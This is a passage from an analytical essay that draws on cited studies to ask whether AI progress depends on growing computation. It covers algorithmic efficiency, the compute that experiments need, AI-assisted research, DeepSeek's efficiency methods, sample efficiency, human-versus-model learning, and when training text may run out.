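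GPT-2, a model from 2019, is a more encouraging example. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match its loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Part of that progress comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements in the contest made training 33 times faster. The research organisation METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed took about 16 hours of human work, so the whole gain would have taken roughly 5,600 hours.

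Researchers can therefore make a lot of progress on a small, fixed target if enough of them work on it. But the contest rewards speed on one task, so the improvements may not carry over to others. Some of the improvements probably make better use of the chip without reducing the number of operations.

Better data may be the kind of progress that depends least on growing computation. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. But filtering the same web pages more carefully has limited benefits, and Patel and Han expect it to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

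### The computation that experiments need

Researchers also need computation to find better algorithms. In 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into the final training runs of its models, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

Many of these experiments have to be large. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described how an idea can work in a small model and fail in a big one. Other ideas, such as the transformer, look less impressive at small scale, so a laboratory that can run only small experiments may reject the ideas that would have helped it most.

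A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past inventions would not have happened if computation had never become cheaper. Researchers found them by trial and error, and might not have run some of the experiments at twice the price. This is plausible but hard to test, because computation was getting cheaper over the same period that researchers made these inventions.

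Economists ask how far a laboratory could replace experiments with more research labour. Researchers with more time could design each experiment better, or learn more from small ones. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its computation per researcher when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computation. If the elasticity is above 1, labour and computation can largely replace each other, but if it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other, and extra labour eventually adds little without more experiments.

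Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the staff, wages and computation of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got two opposite answers:

| What researchers are assumed to need | Elasticity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Any computation | 2.58 | Labour can largely replace computation |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10, indistinguishable from zero | Labour can't replace experiments |

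The answers differ because the largest models kept growing. A laboratory with ten times as much computation can run ten times as many experiments of a fixed size. But if its largest model is also ten times bigger, it can run no more experiments at that scale than before. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of each large experiment rose faster than wages.

The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computation for research as for training. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate in particular, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, leaves the effect of shortages of compute for experiments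 and training to future research.

If growth in computation slowed, the largest models would grow more slowly too, so a laboratory could still run about as many large experiments as before. But it could no longer count on the fast-growing resources it had throughout the period when researchers measured algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They therefore assume that research effort tripled each year while algorithms improved threefold. If that relationship held and research effort grew only 1.5-fold a year, algorithms would eventually improve only 1.5-fold a year.

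### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could supply the missing research effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would be enough for AI progress to speed up even if computation and the number of human researchers stayed constant. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, which helps them find still better algorithms. Progress speeds up if each round of this loop brings a larger improvement than the last. Otherwise it slows down, because good ideas get harder to find.

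Their calculation has three parts:

1. Tripling research effort has gone with a tripling of algorithmic efficiency, so they set the return to research at 1.
2. Improving algorithms by 1% raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, less than the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

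The 15% depends on the uncertain estimates of algorithmic progress. Here is the same calculation with other rates, still assuming that research effort triples each year:

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.57 times (Patel and Han's small models) | 37% |
| 3 times (the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use) | 15% |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 7% |

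With tenfold progress, 9% per point would already be enough. But if much of that progress came from growing computation, the calculation overstates the contribution of research effort, and the true threshold is higher. Epoch AI makes both points and concludes that rapid acceleration without more computation is possible but less likely than its author had thought.

AI systems would relieve a shortage of computation most if they chose experiments better than people do, because laboratories could then learn as much from fewer experiments. There is some evidence that they can. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models.

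So far, though, AI systems seem to be best at easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to a robot that can pick only low-hanging fruit. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version of the NanoGPT contest entry, and The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions there.

AI researchers also need computation. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, shows the median OpenAI researcher spending about $600 a day on coding agents by late August, up from almost nothing in February. Over 250 working days, that would be $150,000. If chips stopped getting cheaper, this kind of labour would become cheaper only through better algorithms.

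Progress could still be fast with limited computation. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill list shortages of data, training compute and experiments as possible obstacles, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### DeepSeek under US export controls

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a rare example of a leading laboratory that could not buy the best chips. US rules introduced in October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips less than half as fast. A year after the first rules, the United States restricted the H800 too. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

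DeepSeek's technical reports describe three main ways of saving computation or memory:

- **Sparse expert layers.** Each of these layers contains 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that is always active. The model sends each token to only eight of the 256, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.
- **Compressed attention.** To generate text, a model has to store information about all the earlier tokens. DeepSeek compresses this information. In its previous model, V2, this and related changes cut the memory needed by 93% compared with an older DeepSeek model.
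- **Low precision.** DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

Because the connections between chips were slow, DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, which reduced the data the chips had to exchange.

Training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million. A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar ability released five months earlier, shows where most of the saving came from:

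| Model | Training text | Parameters used per token | Operations for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion tokens | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion tokens | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

DeepSeek used less than a tenth of the computation but almost as much text. In this case, scarce chips coincided with better compute efficiency, meaning less computation per example, while sample efficiency hardly changed.

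The comparison with Llama probably makes DeepSeek's methods look more powerful than they are, because Meta had chosen a simple design that uses every parameter for every token. In the published estimates that Gundlach and colleagues use, sparse expert layers give only about a twofold gain. It is also unclear how much the chip shortage contributed. Google had published models with sparse expert layers years earlier, without such a shortage, and every developer has reason to cut costs.

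DeepSeek could also build on its rivals' results. Its reasoning model R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, but by then OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort. Epoch AI thinks rapid software progress makes DeepSeek's quick catch-up less surprising, especially if DeepSeek learned a lot from other models' outputs through distillation. A laboratory at the frontier has no better model to learn from and has to pay for more of its own failed experiments. DeepSeek had to pay for failures too, and its $5.6 million excludes all the research and trial runs before the final training run.

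## Whether learning from fewer examples saves computation

Learning from fewer examples saves no computation if each example takes correspondingly more work, as the bird photographs showed, and most methods that need fewer examples do more work on each one. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) attributes the expense of training language models to the trillions of words they learn from. A model that learned from as few words as a child hears would be much cheaper to train only if the extra work on each word didn't cancel the saving.

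Training compute is the product of three quantities:

training compute = examples × passes over the examples × operations per example in each pass

For a language model, the examples are tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 1 billion parameters on one pass through 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Suppose a new method lets the model learn as much from 2 billion tokens. If one pass is still enough, training takes a tenth of the computation. If the model needs ten passes, training takes as much computation as before, and if it also needs three times as many parameters, training takes three times as much.

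### Getting more out of the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a language model can become on a fixed amount of text if computation is unlimited. Using 200 million tokens of web text, they first tried the usual remedies for a shortage of text, training on it several times and enlarging the model. Both helped until the models began to overfit, fitting the training text more closely but predicting new text less well. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

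Two changes helped the models learn more from the text. The first was much stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters toward zero. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount, and the loss then kept falling as models grew. The second was training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. Two models with 300 million parameters each did better than one with 600 million. One theory is that a single model tends to rely on only some of the patterns in the text, while separately trained models learn different ones.

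The best group, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues also extrapolate to infinitely many models of infinite size, which raises the figure to 5.17. They tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict a similar advantage with more text. The largest models train on roughly 10,000 times as much, so applying that prediction to them is also a long extrapolation.

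By the rule that Kim and colleagues used for groups, each of the five models is trained on the text 16 times, which by the formula takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations in total. A single 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay is trained on the text eight times and performs as well as the usual method does with 2.09 times as much text. Going from one model to five took ten times the computation and reduced the text needed by a further 44%.

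The advice of Hoffmann and colleagues works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. A laboratory with plenty of text that followed it would use the same 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations to train one model of about 1.1 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, which is more than 100 times as much text as the five models had.

Distillation can replace such a group with one model that takes less computation to run. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by a group of eight models. It kept 83% of the group's advantage and took an eighth as much computation to run. But the developer still has to train the eight models, generate the text and then train the ninth.

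They also describe a case that may have saved both text and computation. They took Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already trained on general text, and trained copies on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. Four copies averaged together scored 40.4% on three mathematics tests, while one copy trained on the whole collection scored 39.2%. Four copies process 16 billion tokens in each pass, so the group used less training compute if each copy made no more than four passes. The comparison favours the group, though, because the 73-billion-token run kept its original settings, and smaller batches alone had raised the score of a single copy trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

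Another way to get more out of limited text is to do more operations per token without adding parameters. In an ordinary transformer each layer has its own parameters, so adding layers makes the network larger and more likely to overfit. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) passed each token through the same layer repeatedly. With 10 million words of training text, the average score on three tests rose until the layer had run 16 times and then fell slightly. The best score was 46.2, against 45.1 for the best ordinary transformer. With 100 million words, their largest model beat an ordinary one with three times as many parameters, but it took much more computation.

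Gülbahar and colleagues write that "our goal is not to improve compute efficiency". They cite Sutton's essay and treat the problem as how to use spare computation. This is reasonable at their smaller scale, because a competitive model trains in minutes on a single GPU.

### Learning games from less play

In reinforcement learning, the examples are the steps a program takes in its environment. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used training curves from published papers to compare how many steps successive programs needed to reach a fixed score. The starting point for the Atari video games was DQN, a 2015 program that learned from 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second.

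| Tasks | Time for sample efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Atari games | 10 to 18 months |
| Controlling a simulated body, given its exact position and speed | 5 to 24 months |
| Controlling a simulated body from images | 4 to 9 months |

These rates are fast, but they don't measure compute efficiency. Dorner notes that some of the improvement at a fixed number of frames may have come from larger networks or from training on the same frames several times. The published curves don't show how much came from these changes and how much from better algorithms.

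Few developers were trying to save frames. Between 2015 and the end of the period Dorner studied, the most ambitious projects increased the number of frames they used 450-fold, to 90 billion per game, or about 48 years of play. The best Atari scores doubled about every 12 months when programs could use any number of frames and every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million, so roughly half the progress came from more play.

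Extra play was cheap because it took place in a simulator. On one set of simulated tasks, a system could process a billion frames for about $25. A robot that recorded 60 frames a second would need more than six months to collect that many and could break before it finished. Sample efficiency is therefore worth much more to a company that trains robots than to one that trains programs to play games, even if both pay the same for computation.

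Researchers quickly found ways to learn from less play once they looked for them. In 2019, two of the best results with very little play came from Rainbow, a program from 2017, with different settings. Later programs learned Atari games from about two hours of play. One of them, BBF (2023), updates its network eight times for every action it takes, while DQN updated its network once every four actions, so BBF does 32 times as many updates per action. BBF takes so few actions that its total number of updates is still about a sixteenth of DQN's, but each update involves far more arithmetic because its network is much larger.

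### When both examples and computation fall

Some methods need fewer examples without adding computation elsewhere. The clearest evidence comes from physics, where researchers can build exact knowledge into a network. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it and its energy stays the same. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, but an equivariant network is built so that rotating the input always rotates the predicted forces in the same way.

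Sutton's argument suggests that this advantage should fade with more computation, as the ordinary network learns the rule for itself. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found the opposite. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures and fitted a scaling law to each. The table converts their exponents into the increase needed to halve the error:

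| Network | More examples needed, if examples are the limit | More computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotation rule | 9.4 times | 132 times |
| Rule built in with simple vectors | 5.9 times | 55 times |
| Rule built in with distances and angles among up to four atoms | 4.0 times | 15 times |
| Rule built in with more detailed geometric quantities | 2.5 times | 5.6 times |

The networks with the most geometry built in needed the fewest extra examples and the least extra computation, and their lead grew with scale. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured computation in GPU hours, which matters because equivariant networks often run less efficiently on GPUs.

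They also tried to teach the rule to the ordinary network by showing it five rotated copies of each molecule. This slightly improved its sample efficiency, but it took six times the computation and did not change how quickly the error fell as computation grew. The rule therefore saved computation only when the designers built it into the network.

An earlier experiment found a smaller benefit. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained transformers to predict how solid objects fall and collide. When trained with 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant transformer had about half the error of the ordinary one. By their scaling law, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times the computation to match it. But models with the same number of operations could differ by up to tenfold in training time, and the equivariant design was one of the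 slower ones. Much of the saving could disappear on existing hardware.

The equivariant transformer's lead did not grow in this experiment. If extrapolated, the two fitted curves would meet at about 10²⁷ operations, roughly Nesov's estimate for the largest language models of 2026, but the exponents are too uncertain to say whether they really would. When Brehmer and colleagues limited the number of examples, the ordinary transformer could match the equivariant one by training on randomly rotated copies, but only after thousands of passes.

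Both experiments used very little computation by the standards of language models, and they concern problems where the built-in rule is exactly true. Even in such problems, building in the rule doesn't always help. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, and its developers chose an ordinary design and trained it on rotated copies of the data. Colour constancy, Brooks's example, holds only approximately, and nobody has written down comparable rules for most of what language models learn. These results therefore support building in knowledge where people can state it exactly, which is also where Sutton's argument was weakest.

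Better selection of data can also save both data and computation. If a developer removes pages that contribute little to training, the model is trained on fewer tokens, and each token takes the same amount of computation as before. Patel and Han's results with better data, described earlier, are an example.

Transfer, in which a model uses what it learned from one task on another, saves both examples and computation only if the earlier training is used for many tasks. Suppose general training takes 1,000 units of computation, after which each new task takes one unit instead of 50. A developer with ten tasks would use 1,010 units instead of 500, while one with 100 tasks would use 1,100 instead of 5,000. Language models have so many uses that the general training is usually worth the computation, though it requires a great deal of text.

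### People and language models in numbers

People are the usual example of learning from little data. A child encounters roughly 100 million words by adolescence, or about 130 million tokens. The brain's computation is harder to estimate. In a 2020 study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match it. Estimates based on how neurons work ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁵, matching eighteen years of brain activity would take about 5.7 × 10²³ operations.

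Llama 3.1 405B is a useful comparison because Meta published both its amount of training text and its training compute:

| | Person | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of language | 130 million | 15.6 trillion |
| Total operations | 5.7 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations per token | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 × 10¹² |

The model needed about 120,000 times as much language as a person but only about 67 times as much computation, so the person used roughly 1,800 times as many operations per token. If these figures are right, people learn from little language partly by doing far more computation on each word. A machine that learned in the same way could still take less computation to train than present models. It would use less than 1/1,700 of the 10²⁷ operations that Nesov estimates for the largest models of 2026.

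Estimates of the brain's computing speed vary too widely to rely on that saving. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, a person would use 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations by the age of 18, more than it took to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 10¹³ operations a second, the total would be a hundredth of what the central estimate gives.

The comparison also mixes different kinds of learning. Most of the brain's work goes into seeing, moving and keeping the body running, so dividing all of it by the number of words exaggerates the computation behind each word. Counting only words leaves out most of what a child learns from, including several hundred million waking seconds of sight, sound and touch. The two learners also end up with different abilities, so their sample efficiency can't be compared directly. Llama 3.1 405B can state facts from far more fields than any person can, while a teenager can cook a meal in an unfamiliar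 kitchen.

#### Whether evolution did the training

One objection is that a child's brain already contains the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If evolution did most of the training, the right comparison for a newborn is a language model that has finished its general training. Such a model can also learn a new task from a few examples. People would then be less remarkable learners, and a machine that started from nothing would probably not match them.

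Another reply, besides Sutskever's point about mathematics and programming, is that the human genome is too small for evolution to have passed on anything like the store of facts in a trained model. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds about 750 megabytes. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than a thousand times as much.

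A short program can still describe a very good way of learning, just as the code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the finished model. Evolution may have found such a method, along with useful starting connections and a sense of what to attend to. The objection then applies more to the computation needed to discover human-like learning than to the computation needed to use it. Evolution's search took an enormous number of lifetimes, and researchers might need many computationally intensive experiments to find something equivalent. Once they had found it, though, each new model would need only the computation for its own learning.

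### Training on a child's quantity of text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Its history illustrates how computation can replace text. In 2024, models trained on more passes through the text did better, which gave an advantage to groups with more computers. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that the organisers therefore limited total training to 1 billion words, counting repeats, or 100 million in the smaller track. The organisers also thought it unrealistic for a learner to meet the same sentence dozens or hundreds of times.

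With that limit in place, progress on language tasks was modest. In the 100-million-word track, the best new entry scored 58.4, below the 63.0 scored by the best version of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. In the 10-million-word track, the winning entry beat GPT-BERT by one point. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between training compute and overall score in either track, but the new rule had removed one of the main ways to use compute, so this result doesn't show that compute had stopped helping. The most successful entries changed the network design or the training task. Curriculum learning, which presents text in a planned order, often from easy to hard, was the most popular approach but not among the most effective.

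The models learned unevenly from so little text. On a test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, some did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On a broader set of tests of language understanding, they remained well below people. Their knowledge of the world was weaker still. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest score on one test of such knowledge among entries in the 100-million-word track of 2026, only 59.5%, where guessing would score 50%. Almost every sentence shows how grammar works, but a particular fact may appear once in 100 million words or not at all.

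The organisers also found that models trained on so few words could not reliably learn a task from a prompt. They cite earlier research in which the circuits for this ability formed only after a model had been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A person reads or hears perhaps a twentieth of that by adolescence. Present language models can therefore learn a task from a few examples only after they have been trained on a great many.

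*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. The two English tracks remained, and the 2026 rules described in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) kept the limits on repeated reading. Most entries have improved little on the baseline, a version of GPT-2, which is an old design. A model that scored less than one point above the baseline ranked 53rd of 127 on overall score.

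*Qwenfant* (2026) scored 11 points above its baseline and ranked first in the multilingual track when it was submitted. Its developers used a larger model and split text into single characters. They also had a large language model summarise the English training text and translate it into the other two languages. That model had been trained on far more text than the contest allows. One track of the 2025 contest explicitly allowed such help, and its winner learned to write stories using scores from a Llama model.

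### Whether text or computation runs out first

Learning from fewer examples becomes valuable when a laboratory has more computation than it has text to train on. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold. If developers divide computation between parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, four times the computation requires about twice the text, so at those rates developers will eventually run out of text.

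In 2024 Epoch AI put the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation gives a similar date. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 10²⁷ operations that Nesov estimates for the largest models of 2026 call for about 58 trillion tokens. The full 300 trillion would suit a model trained with about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, 27 times as many. How soon that happens depends on how fast training compute grows:

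| Growth in training compute | Year in which the largest model needs 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| 5 times a year (the trend since 2020) | 2028 |
| 2.9 times a year (Nesov's estimate to 2031) | 2029 |
| 1.4 times a year (Nesov's estimate once spending stops growing) | 2036 |
| None | Never |

The dates could easily be wrong by several years. Epoch AI's range for the stock ran from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, which moves the 2029 date by about two years in either direction. Developers who train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to use will run out of text sooner. Repeating text delays that point. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite an earlier finding that a few passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text. If four passes were equivalent to four times the text, training compute could grow another 16-fold before text became the limit, which would take about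 two and a half years at Nesov's rate.

For general text, then, computation is still the tighter limit in late 2026 because of the shortages of chips and power described earlier. In narrower fields, data is already scarce. The mathematical collection that Kim and colleagues used has only 73 billion tokens, and robots must collect much of their experience in real time. ICLR Blogposts adds that some subjects are so rare in human writing that no collection will cover them all, and that models will keep needing new text because the world changes.

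A laboratory that is short of text but has computation to spare can gain from strong weight decay, repeated training on the same text, and ensembles of models. When computation is scarce, it gains from methods that do less work on each token, which DeepSeek used while training on almost as much text as Meta. Only methods that save both text and computation, such as exact built-in rules and better data selection, help in both cases.

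If computation stopped getting cheaper, developers would therefore have less reason to build models that learn from few examples. Their training runs would grow more slowly, so the existing text would last longer, as the table shows. The extra passes and larger models that make up for missing text would also cost more than if chips kept improving. Developers have the most reason to pursue sample efficiency when computation is plentiful and text is scarce, which is the opposite of what the redirection argument assumes.
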